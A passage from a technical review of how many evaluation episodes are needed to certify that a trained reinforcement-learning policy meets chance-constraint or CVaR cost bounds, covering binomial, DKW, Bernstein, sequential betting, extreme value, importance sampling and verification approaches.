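If 100 episodes all cost 0, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 3.0%. But a policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of its episodes and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, and it would produce the same sample 37% of the time.

To bound CVaR without assuming a shape for the tail, the evaluator needs a maximum possible cost, M. For a velocity task with 1,000 steps, M = 1,000. If a fraction p of episodes have some cost, with p at most α, the worst case is that each of them costs M, which makes CVaR equal to pM/α. Requiring this to be at most d gives p ≤ αd/M. For α = 0.1 and d = 25, that is p ≤ 0.0025. When every observed episode costs 0, the zero-violation formula applies with αd/M in place of α:

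$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha d/M)} \ \approx\ \frac{3M}{\alpha d}.$$

This comes to 1,197 episodes, even if every one has zero cost. No method can pass a policy on fewer without further assumptions. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in slightly more than 0.25% of episodes violates the CVaR bound, yet about 5.01% of the time it produces 1,196 zero-cost episodes in a row. Any test that passed it on those data would exceed its permitted error rate.

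OQ-SAC's policies on HalfCheetah have an average CVaR of 0, estimated from 100 episodes per policy. For a policy with no cost in 100 episodes, the binomial upper bound on the true CVaR is still 295. Such a policy may well be safe, but calling it safe assumes that it has no rare, high-cost episodes. A direct reason to believe this, such as knowing that the robot cannot reach the speed limit, would help more than another hundred episodes.

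The requirement rises with M. In navigation tasks that add up several cost signals, the best case doubles to 2,396 episodes with two signals and reaches 4,792 with four. Shorter episodes do not necessarily lower the requirement. The ORAC evaluation uses 400 steps and a budget of 10, so the ratio of M to d is still 40 and the requirement is still 1,197 episodes.

Small positive costs also raise the requirement. If no episode costs more than some level t, and p̄ is the upper bound on the probability of exceeding t, then setting η = t in the Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives

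$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \le\ t+\frac{\bar p}{\alpha}(M-t).$$

For t = 20, the upper bound is within a budget of 25 only after about 5,900 episodes with no cost above 20. The evaluator must choose t before running the test.

### General bounds for costs with a known maximum

The binomial argument is simple because it ignores everything about the costs except whether they exceed t. Several published inequalities use the whole sample. Brown proved one in 2007. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate it as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ, and for costs between a and M,

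$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha + (M-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

For 100 episodes with costs from 0 to 1,000, the added margin is 1,431, which exceeds the maximum possible cost. Brown's inequality also assumes a continuous distribution, but episode costs on these suites are whole numbers and many are zero.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, removed the continuity assumption. They report that their upper bound is usually tighter than Brown's, though it can be looser. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the true cumulative distribution of costs can lie from the sample's. At confidence 1 − δ, the true curve is nowhere more than

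$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

below the sample curve. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite the resulting bound in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}M \qquad (\varepsilon<\alpha).$$

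The bound assumes that a fraction ε of all episodes have the maximum cost, M, and that the rest of the worst tenth have the highest costs in the sample. If ε is at least α, maximum-cost episodes make up the whole tail and the bound equals M. At 95% confidence and 100 episodes, ε is 0.122, above α = 0.1, so the bound is 1,000 regardless of the observed costs. It falls below 1,000 only with at least 150 episodes.

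If every episode has zero cost, the bound reduces to εM/α, which is 387 at 1,000 episodes and 122 at 10,000. Reducing it to 25 requires ε to be at most 0.0025, which takes about 240,000 episodes, two hundred times as many as the binomial route needs. Brown's inequality would require about 328,000.

The difference arises because the DKW inequality allows the same error ε everywhere on the curve. An error of order 1/√n is realistic for a fraction near one half, but at the extreme end, where the evaluator has seen no violations, the uncertainty is only about 3/n.

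The published paper by Thomas and Learned-Miller stated that the upper bound does not depend on the maximum cost. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, stating that the bound depends on the maximum but not the minimum. Readers who relied on the original sentence could wrongly conclude that a maximum of 1,000 does not affect the bound.

Bounds that adapt to the sample do better. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) derives one whose margin shrinks when the sample CVaR is small. For a single frozen policy with zero sample CVaR, the margin is proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n. With the paper's constants, a verdict in this case takes about 14,200 episodes at 95% confidence.

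*Quantile Risk Control* describes a curve based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which is tighter in the tails because the extreme order statistics vary less. Even a cruder version, which divides the 5% error equally among all n order statistics, would establish the CVaR bound after about 4,600 zero-cost episodes. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) searches for the worst distribution consistent with the data. Its CVaR bounds were consistently tighter than those from two earlier methods in experiments with beta-distributed variables, but they also generally require bounded costs.

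A band around the whole curve has one advantage over a bound on a single quantity, which is that it can bound several quantities at once without dividing the permitted error among them. Budde and colleagues use the DKW inequality this way to bound the mean, quantiles and CVaR from the same simulations. They also show that the opposite tail is much easier to bound when rewards are non-negative, because zero is already a lower limit and no maximum has to be assumed. For one benchmark model with such rewards, their interval for the CVaR of the lowest 30% of outcomes runs from 4.56 to 10.14 after 100 simulations and from 7.28 to 9.21 after 1,000.

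### A policy with realistic costs

Every method needs fewer episodes when all observed costs are zero. For the invented policy with a CVaR of 23, the DKW-based bound would take about 36 million episodes to fall to the budget of 25, because it exceeds the budget if more than about 0.02% of episodes have the maximum cost.

A better distribution-free option uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev form with η fixed in advance. The average of (C − η)⁺ is then an ordinary mean of a bounded variable. The empirical Bernstein inequality bounds such a mean using the sample variance V and the range R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

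$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

For the invented policy with η = 15, V is about 12 and R is 985. The true mean excess is 0.8, and CVaR ≤ 25 corresponds to a mean excess of at most 1.0. The bound falls to 1.0 at about 53,000 episodes. The second term, which depends on the maximum possible cost of 1,000, accounts for most of that number, although the policy's costs hardly ever come near that maximum. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is about 53 million simulation steps, compared with the one million Tetteh and Fleming used to train each navigation policy.

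### Sample sizes for an approximate verdict

The normal interval needs far fewer episodes because it estimates the variance from the sample and ignores the possibility of unseen extremes. Its standard error depends on e, the gap between CVaR and VaR, and on v, the variance of cost within the tail. If z₁ is the normal score for the confidence level and z₂ the score for the desired power, the required number of episodes is

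$$n=\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,\big(v+(1-\alpha)e^2\big)}{\alpha\,(d-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}.$$

The invented policy has e = 8 and v = 64, and its CVaR is 2 below the budget of 25. A one-sided 95% bound has z₁ = 1.645. With z₂ = 0, the formula gives about 820 episodes. At about 820 episodes, the upper confidence bound equals the budget on average, so the policy passes only about half the time. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842 and the formula gives about 1,880 episodes, or 1.9 million steps.

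The other invented policy has a CVaR of 27, which is 2 above the budget. Showing that it violates the bound takes about 4,230 episodes at 80% power, because its tail is more spread out.

By the same formula, a policy with a tail shaped like the first policy's needs a CVaR of roughly 16, about 8.7 below the budget, for an 80% chance of passing with 100 episodes. If the CVaR is between 16 and 25, the verdict will often be undecided.

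These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the normal interval's true coverage is below 95%. The evaluator also has to know e and v before choosing n. A pilot of a few hundred episodes can supply rough values, but the main test should then use new episodes, because a pilot that happened to look favourable would otherwise affect both the choice of n and the verdict.

The number of tail episodes is a better guide to precision than the total number of episodes. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that, for the hardest pairs of forecasts of extreme outcomes, the number of observations needed to compare them grows like 1/α, but the number of tail events needed does not. A test at α = 0.01 therefore needs about ten times as many episodes as one at α = 0.1 if the tail shapes and gaps are similar.

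### Establishing a violation

Showing that a policy fails the CVaR bound can be much easier than showing that it passes, because the evaluator does not need a maximum cost. CVaR is at least as large as VaR, so a sample that establishes a violation of the chance constraint also establishes one of the CVaR bound. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, 16 episodes over the cost limit are enough. In the hazard experiment on PointGoal1, the policies with four, eight and sixteen hazards each had more than 30, so they violate both bounds at 95% confidence.

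Fewer violations can be enough if they are severe. Suppose that six of 100 episodes cost at least 100, a level the evaluator chose beforehand. The lower confidence bound on the probability of such an episode is 2.6%. Because costs are never negative, CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least 0.026 × 100/0.1 = 26, which is above the budget, although the chance constraint would still be undecided.

Thomas and Learned-Miller also give a lower bound on CVaR and prove that it is always tighter than Brown's. With 100 episodes at 95% confidence, it amounts to discarding the 12 or so highest costs and averaging the next ten. Coelho finds a similar asymmetry in forecasting, where data alone can show that the less cautious of two CVaR forecasts is worse, but showing that it is better requires an assumption about the tail.

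### Stopping early

An evaluator can legitimately run more episodes when the verdict is undecided. But repeating a 5% test on the growing sample raises the chance of a wrongful pass, because a policy that violates the bound could pass by luck each time.

Suppose an evaluator tests for α = 0.1 after 29, 46, 61, 76 and 89 episodes, and stops with a pass as soon as the number of violations is at most 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively. Each of these is a valid 5% test on its own, but a policy with a true violation rate of 10%, or very slightly more, passes one of the five in about 11% of evaluations. If the evaluator keeps adding episodes and testing indefinitely, such a policy is certain to pass eventually.

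Dividing the permitted error among the looks fixes this. For five planned looks, each can use a 1% test, so the evaluator needs 44 violation-free episodes instead of 29 to pass at the earliest opportunity. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a schedule that needs no limit on the number of looks. Look j receives an error of

$$\delta_j=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 j^2},$$

and these errors add up to δ because the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the early looks receive 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. An evaluator who looks after 100 episodes and again after 200 could pass the policy with up to four violations at the first look and up to nine at the second. A single test planned for 200 episodes would allow 12.

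With Hoeffding's inequality, as in that paper, checking the results after every episode under this schedule widens the margin around the observed rate. At 100 episodes, the margin is 25 percentage points, twice the margin for a single planned test.

Anytime-valid methods allow a look after every episode more efficiently. An anytime-valid confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes how to construct one by betting. For each candidate value, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and places bets that are fair if the candidate is correct. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator rejects the candidate if it does.

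For the chance constraint, the gambler can bet against the claim that the violation probability is 10% or more:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. After each episode within budget, multiply the wealth by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056.
3. After each violation, multiply it by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.
4. Declare the constraint satisfied once the wealth reaches 20.

At a true violation rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, the gambler loses on average. These multipliers suit a policy with a true rate near 5%. With them, a run without violations passes after 56 episodes, compared with 29 in the fixed test, and a run with four violations can pass after 111 episodes instead of 89.

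In return, the evaluator never has to guess the sample size. A policy with a true rate of 5% is certain to pass eventually, after about 180 episodes on average, whereas the fixed test with 179 episodes leaves it undecided 19% of the time. A policy with a 2% rate passes after about 77 episodes on average. Each multiplier is the probability of the observed outcome at a 5% rate divided by its probability at a 10% rate, which is the idea behind Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Budde and colleagues list that test among the established tools for comparing a simulated probability with a threshold.

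The procedure also needs a way to stop when a policy violates the bound. A second gambler, betting against the claim that the rate is 10% or less, can trigger a "violated" verdict. Otherwise, the evaluator sets a maximum number of episodes and reports "undecided" on reaching it. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how bets should change when there is such a deadline. Bet sizes must depend only on past episodes, or the guarantee fails.

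The same approach extends to CVaR if the evaluator fixes η in advance and bets on the mean of (C − η)⁺. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) cites existing sequential tests of this kind for VaR and CVaR forecasts in finance. In policy evaluation, betting does not remove the dependence on the maximum cost, because the bets must be small enough that an episode with a cost of 1,000 would not bankrupt the gambler. Coelho's sequences use the observed variance and, for tail forecasts, need fewer observations than Hoeffding-type sequences by a factor of order 1/α.

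The final table lists the sample sizes for α = 0.1, d = 25, a maximum cost of 1,000 and one-sided 95% confidence. The rows marked "on average" give the number of episodes at which the bound reaches the budget for a typical sample, so with that many episodes the policy passes only about half the time.

| Verdict sought | Method | Situation | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint satisfied | exact binomial | no violations | 29 |
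| Chance constraint satisfied | exact binomial | 4 violations | 89 |
| Chance constraint satisfied | exact binomial | true rate 5%, 80% power | 179 |
| Chance constraint satisfied | sequential betting | true rate 5%, mean stopping time | about 180 |
| Chance constraint satisfied | exact binomial | true rate 8%, 80% power | about 1,300 |
| CVaR bound satisfied | exact binomial | every episode costs 0 | 1,197 |
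| CVaR bound satisfied | Mhammedi and colleagues | every episode costs 0 | about 14,200 |
| CVaR bound satisfied | DKW | every episode costs 0 | about 240,000 |
| CVaR bound satisfied | normal approximation | true CVaR 23, on average | about 820 |
| CVaR bound satisfied | normal approximation | true CVaR 23, 80% power | about 1,880 |
| CVaR bound satisfied | empirical Bernstein | true CVaR 23, on average | about 53,000 |
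| CVaR bound satisfied | DKW | true CVaR 23, on average | about 36 million |
| CVaR bound violated | normal approximation | true CVaR 27, 80% power | about 4,230 |

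## Estimating tails too rare to count directly

Counting becomes impractical when α is very small. At α = 0.001, establishing the chance constraint at 95% confidence takes 2,995 violation-free episodes. Establishing a CVaR bound of 25 by counting takes about 120,000 zero-cost episodes if an episode can cost up to 1,000. With 100 episodes, the CVaR estimate at this level is the highest cost observed. An evaluator can instead assume a shape for the cost distribution, run more of the episodes that are likely to fail, or analyse the policy's network directly. Each approach relies on assumptions that may not be testable with the evaluation episodes.

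### Estimates from the mean and standard deviation

Every episode contributes to the sample mean μ and standard deviation σ, so both are usually steadier than an average of the few worst costs. If costs followed a Gaussian distribution, these two numbers would determine the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where φ is the standard normal density and z_α is the (1 − α) percentile of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1 this is μ + 1.755σ.

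Cantelli's inequality makes no assumption about shape. For any λ > 0,

$$P(C-\mu\ge\lambda)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives λ = σ√((1 − α)/α), so VaR is at most μ + 3σ at α = 0.1. This is also the limit on CVaR derived earlier from the standard deviation. Tangri and Calliess note that, over all distributions with a given mean and variance, the worst possible VaR always equals the worst possible CVaR. A policy that passes the Cantelli test therefore meets both the VaR and the CVaR bound.

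The policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and 10 that cost 100 has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The Gaussian formula underestimates its CVaR, giving about 63 instead of 100, and overestimates its VaR, giving 48 instead of 0. The Cantelli limit on CVaR is 100, which matches the true value. For any policy whose episodes have one of two costs, the Gaussian formula underestimates CVaR at α = 0.1 when the higher cost occurs in about 4% to 24% of episodes, and overestimates it otherwise.

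The choice of shape matters more as α falls. The table shows how many standard deviations CVaR lies above the mean.

| Tail level α | Gaussian | Exponential | Cantelli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 6.91 | 31.6 |

Tangri and Calliess measured the error from assuming Gaussian costs on agents they trained to satisfy a chance constraint at α = 0.02. The budget was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on EcoAnt, an Ant task that charges for energy use, and 5.0 on a version of PointGoal1. If costs were Gaussian, the violation probabilities would be around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The observed rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher.

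At the same distances, Cantelli's inequality allows violation rates of up to 2.6% and 3.8%, whereas the average realised rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. The Cantelli limit is conservative, so it can reject good policies. On EcoAnt, all 30 training runs met the chance constraint but failed the Cantelli version. The realised rates are averages over the second half of training, so each one covers a series of policies.

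*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) tests the Gaussian assumption on a toy problem called SpyGame. A spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission, and riskier missions bring more information (the reward) but leave more traces (the cost). In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, a spy retires after five missions unless the average reward exceeds 0.15, which splits the costs into two clusters.

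One experiment compared two versions of WCSAC trained against CVaR at α = 0.1, one with a cost critic that assumes a Gaussian and one with a critic that learns the quantiles of cost. Each final policy ran for 10,000 episodes, which gives 1,000 tail episodes. Both versions met the bound on the one-peaked game, but the Gaussian version exceeded its budget of 15 on the two-peaked game, while the quantile version did not. Over five runs at other tail levels, the Gaussian version was safe on the two-peaked game for α between 0.7 and 1 and became increasingly unsafe as α fell.

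Both formulas return 0 when the sample contains no costly episode, just as the ordinary CVaR estimate does. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the Cantelli estimate grows like 1/(qN), where q is the fraction of episodes with any cost and N is the number of episodes. The estimate therefore stays stable as α shrinks only if costs are common. The Cantelli guarantee holds for the true mean and variance, so an evaluator who uses sample estimates has to allow for their error.

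### Fitting a curve to the highest costs

Extreme value theory makes an assumption about the tail alone. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) proposes it for samples with few observations in the tail. The evaluator picks a threshold u and keeps the excesses C − u of the episodes that cost more than u. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

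$$P(C-u\le x \mid C>u)\ \approx\ 1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail dies away. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, ξ = 0 an exponential tail, and a negative ξ a tail that stops at u − β/ξ. If a fraction ζ of episodes exceed u, then for any α below ζ and any ξ below 1,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\beta-\xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

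At ξ = 0, VaR is u + β ln(ζ/α) and CVaR is VaR + β. The formulas extrapolate from the level ζ, where the evaluator has data, to the level α, where there may be none.

The invented policy with a VaR of 15 and a mean excess of 8 has u = 15, ζ = 0.1, β = 8 and ξ = 0. Only the shape, ξ, varies in the table.

| Shape ξ | CVaR at α = 0.1 | VaR at α = 0.001 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 21.7 | 39 | 42 |
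| −0.1 | 22.3 | 45 | 49 |
| 0 | 23.0 | 52 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 62 | 76 |
| 0.2 | 25.0 | 75 | 101 |

These five tails are hard to tell apart at α = 0.1 but differ by a factor of more than two at α = 0.001. With the usual maximum likelihood fit, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. Ten excesses give an error of about 0.3, more than half the range of ξ in the table. A hundred excesses reduce the error to about 0.1. Collecting them takes about 1,000 episodes at this threshold, far fewer than the 100,000 needed to observe 100 costs beyond the 0.001 level.

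A simpler fit matches the mean m and variance s² of the excesses, which gives

$$\xi=\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{m^2}{s^2}\Big),\qquad \beta=\tfrac{m}{2}\Big(1+\frac{m^2}{s^2}\Big).$$

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a fit of this kind and notes that it requires ξ below 1/2, because the variance is infinite otherwise. For the invented sample of 100 episodes whose ten highest costs run from 16 to 42, this fit gives a CVaR of 62 at α = 0.001. If the episode that cost 42 had cost 0, the estimate would be 39.

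A low threshold admits ordinary episodes whose costs need not follow the tail's shape, while a high one leaves too few excesses to fit. A common check is to refit at several higher thresholds and see whether ξ stays roughly constant. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* calls for automatic selection because its threshold changes throughout training. An evaluator testing a frozen policy can inspect the fits by hand, but should choose the threshold on pilot episodes and use new ones to decide whether the policy meets the cost bound.

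In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the mean cost as the threshold. Their agent, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the costs above it and constrains a high quantile of the fitted distribution. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal values are close together, because the theory needs a high threshold. The mean is also a bad threshold when costs form two clusters with the mean between them. The generalised Pareto density is highest at the threshold for any shape parameter ξ above −1, so it cannot represent a gap followed by a cluster.

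**Discrete and bounded costs.** Rounding costs to whole numbers matters little when excesses run to hundreds, but it distorts a fit to excesses of one or two. Zero-cost episodes cause no problem if the threshold is above zero. A cluster of episodes at the maximum cost, as when a runner speeds for the whole episode, is more serious because a smooth curve can't reproduce the spike. A fit can also put probability beyond the maximum. With u = 15, β = 8 and ξ = 0.8, the formula gives a CVaR of nearly 2,000 at α = 0.001, although no episode can cost more than 1,000.

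In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue against fitting tails, citing spikes in the cost distribution near zero and at violation thresholds. Their agent caps each episode's cost at the budget and compares the distribution of capped costs with a reference chosen in advance. The cap makes the comparison steadier, but over-budget episodes costing 26 and 900 count the same, so the comparison cannot show whether a policy meets a CVaR bound.

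No choice of threshold protects against a kind of failure that is missing from the sample. Suppose a robot usually clips hazards, at costs like those in the invented sample, but gets stuck in 0.1% of episodes, at a cost of 900. The CVaR at α = 0.001 is then 900. But about 90% of 100-episode samples contain no such episode, and a fit to one of those samples will typically give a CVaR below 100.

Gao and colleagues fitted generalised Pareto and Gaussian distributions to training costs on eight tasks, and the Pareto fitted more closely by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves, and it is insensitive to the far tail. For example, if the fitted chance of an extreme excess is 0.01 and the true chance is 0.001, the curves differ there by only 0.009.

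They also varied the number of samples in the fit from 10 to 100. EVO kept its cost within the limit with as few as 10 samples on PointCircle1 and with more than 20 on PointGoal1. This shows that the fit is useful for training, but it could be useful without being accurate. In Chemingui and colleagues' runs on PointGoal1, 98.8% of EVO's episodes late in training stayed within the limit, but those episodes returned only 3.7 on average, compared with 9.8 for SteinGate's compliant episodes. Overestimating the tail would also produce high compliance with low returns.

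Direct tests of accuracy come from simulations in statistics. In one setting, the extreme-value estimators in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016) had a root mean squared error more than 47% lower for VaR and more than 58% lower for CVaR than a competing pair, and they were not very sensitive to the number of tail observations used. Together with the coverage results for *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, this supports the method when the true tail has the fitted shape. For episode costs, the evaluator can check the tail's shape only up to the highest cost observed.

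### Running more of the episodes likely to fail

In simulation, the evaluator controls the starting conditions and can concentrate on the dangerous ones. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating how often failures happen.

For both tasks, they train a neural network to predict the probability s(x) that the policy fails from starting condition x. A robust policy produces too few failures to learn from, so they use episodes logged during training, when earlier versions of the agent failed more often. The predictor needs only to rank conditions correctly, since multiplying every s(x) by the same factor changes nothing. The method assumes that early agents fail in ways related to the final one, so the predictor will miss the final policy's failures if they look nothing like the earlier ones.

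The failure search draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy fails. On a simulated humanoid that must stand without falling, it took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. On a simulated car that must not hit a wall, the medians were 5 and 1,000. The humanoid agents had trained for only 300,000 episodes, and a random test of tens of thousands of episodes could easily have found no failures.

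The search found a failure within 33 chosen episodes, but the same humanoid falls about once in 110,000 ordinary episodes, so the search does not measure risk. A percentile bound permits some failures, so a single failure refutes only the claim that no episode exceeds the budget. The search can still reveal a kind of failure that a tail fit would have missed.

To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which oversamples risky conditions and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

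1. Draw a starting condition x from the environment's usual distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √s(x). Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run one episode from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/√s(x) to a running total.
4. After n episodes, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √s(x) over a large number of newly drawn conditions. This average requires no episodes.

The estimate is unbiased for any predictor that gives every condition some chance of acceptance. The square root minimises its variance when the predictor is exact. The method also extends to CVaR if a level η is fixed in advance. Step 3 then adds (C − η)⁺/√s(x) for every episode instead, and the final figure is divided by α before η is added. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, the expected result is at least the true CVaR.

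Suppose that 0.1% of layouts lead to a violation and the evaluator has 1,000 episodes. With random layouts, the standard error is as large as the violation rate. Now suppose that the predictor flags 2% of layouts, including every dangerous one, and the evaluator runs half of the episodes on flagged layouts. The standard error then falls to 20% of the violation rate. If the flagged layouts include only 90% of the dangerous ones, the standard error is 48% of the violation rate.

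In that last case, 95% of evaluations include none of the layouts the predictor missed. Their estimates average 0.09% instead of 0.1%, and their apparent error does not reflect the omission. A predictor that missed most of the dangerous layouts would cause a much larger underestimate in the same way. Reserving a fixed share of episodes for ordinary layouts limits the largest weight and keeps some chance of detecting an unexpected failure. Because the weights differ, the exact binomial bound no longer applies, but bounds for averages of values with a known maximum, such as empirical Bernstein, still do.

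The method should suit the navigation tasks, where the layout determines much of the risk. It should help less on the velocity tasks, because all episodes start from nearly the same posture. Choosing among starting conditions has no benefit if they are all about equally risky.

### Verifying the policy after training

Reachability analysis covers a continuous range of inputs to the policy's network at once, while any number of test episodes covers only a finite set. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a wheeled robot crossing a room with eight obstacles. The paper's agent, VIA, trains under a CVaR constraint on the worst 10% of episodes.

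For a state that the robot visited, each sensor reading is assumed to be wrong by at most 0.01. A verification tool called POLAR passes this range of readings through the network, layer by layer, as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the approximation error. The output is a range of speeds and turning rates that provably includes every action the policy could take within that sensor error, which no amount of sampling could prove.

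The next step, a collision check, is weaker. He and colleagues combine the lowest, middle and highest values of the two controls into nine actions and simulate each for one control interval with a simplified model of the robot's motion. The state counts as safe if none of the nine actions brings the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. They state that the formal guarantee covers only the action ranges and that the collision check does not prove closed-loop safety. The check covers only one step ahead, and only from states on recorded trajectories.

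The safety rate, which is the share of visited states that pass, gives a different ranking from average cost.

| Method | Average cost | Collision rate | States that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| RCPO (constrains mean cost) | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| TD3 (unconstrained) | not reported | 15.0% | 98.4% |

He and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that verification reveals risks that average cost does not. But the collision rate, which needs no verification, already ranks VIA ahead of RCPO. TD3 has a higher safety rate than RCPO, although it collided almost four times as often. In 500 trials on a physical robot, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0% while its safety rate stayed at about 99%.

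The pass rate counts states, and most states in an episode are harmless even when the episode ends in a collision. In episodes that ended in a collision, 85% to 94% of states passed, depending on the method. A percentage of states therefore cannot replace a violation probability or a CVaR, which concern whole episodes. The analysis also takes 2.5 seconds per state on average, so a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode would take about 42 minutes, and the network had to be small (26 units per hidden layer) for the tool to handle it.

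Verification could reduce the number of episodes a percentile test needs by proving a lower maximum cost per episode. A CVaR bound of 25 at α = 0.1 requires 1,197 zero-cost episodes if an episode can cost up to 1,000, but would require only 119 if a proof showed that no episode could cost more than 100. Such a proof would have to cover every starting layout, the full length of the episode and the simulator's dynamics, which is far more than a one-step check from visited states covers.

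## Variation between training seeds

The methods described so far measure one frozen policy. Training that policy involves random numbers, which determine the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and, in the navigation tasks, the layouts on which the robot practises. Running the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different policy, whose worst episodes may be much milder or much more severe.

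### Testing a policy and testing an algorithm

Someone who plans to deploy one saved policy needs to know whether that policy meets the bound. They can find out by running more evaluation episodes with it, and the results of other seeds are irrelevant.

Someone choosing a training algorithm needs to know how often it produces a policy that meets the bound. Estimating this rate takes more training seeds, because each trained policy is a single observation of the algorithm's results. Running one policy for 100,000 episodes would measure the tail of its cost distribution very precisely but reveal almost nothing about the next training run.

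A developer can train several policies and deploy only the best one, so a low pass rate doesn't necessarily rule out an algorithm. But the chosen policy needs a second test on new episodes, just as the best of several checkpoints does. For example, if ten policies all violate the bound slightly and the test wrongly passes each one 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

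### How seeds and episodes contribute to the error

Let θ_s be the true CVaR of the policy from seed s. Across all possible seeds, these values have a mean θ and a variance τ². An estimate from n episodes adds sampling error with variance σ²/n, where σ² for CVaR is (v + (1 − α)e²)/α by the large-sample formula given earlier. If an evaluator trains S seeds, runs n episodes with each policy and averages the S estimates, the variance of that average is

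$$\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Sn}.$$

Adding seeds reduces both terms, while adding episodes per policy reduces only the second. The table uses τ = 10 and the invented policy with a CVaR of 23 and a σ² of 1,216.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error of the average CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 100 | 1.9 |

With three seeds, ten times as many episodes reduce the standard error by only 5%. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 5.8.

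A value of τ near 10 is realistic. For OQ-SAC on Walker2d, Tetteh and Fleming report a mean CVaR of 10.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.1. They compute the standard deviation by dividing by the number of seeds. Dividing by one less, which corrects for estimating the mean from the same seeds, raises it to 11.3. With three seeds, the same correction raises the standard deviation by about 22%.

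The standard deviation of 11.3 reflects both sampling error and differences between policies, because the variance of the per-seed estimates is τ² + σ²/n. If each estimate had a standard error of 3.5, as for the invented policy at 100 episodes, τ would be √(11.3² − 3.5²) ≈ 10.7, so differences between policies would account for most of the spread.

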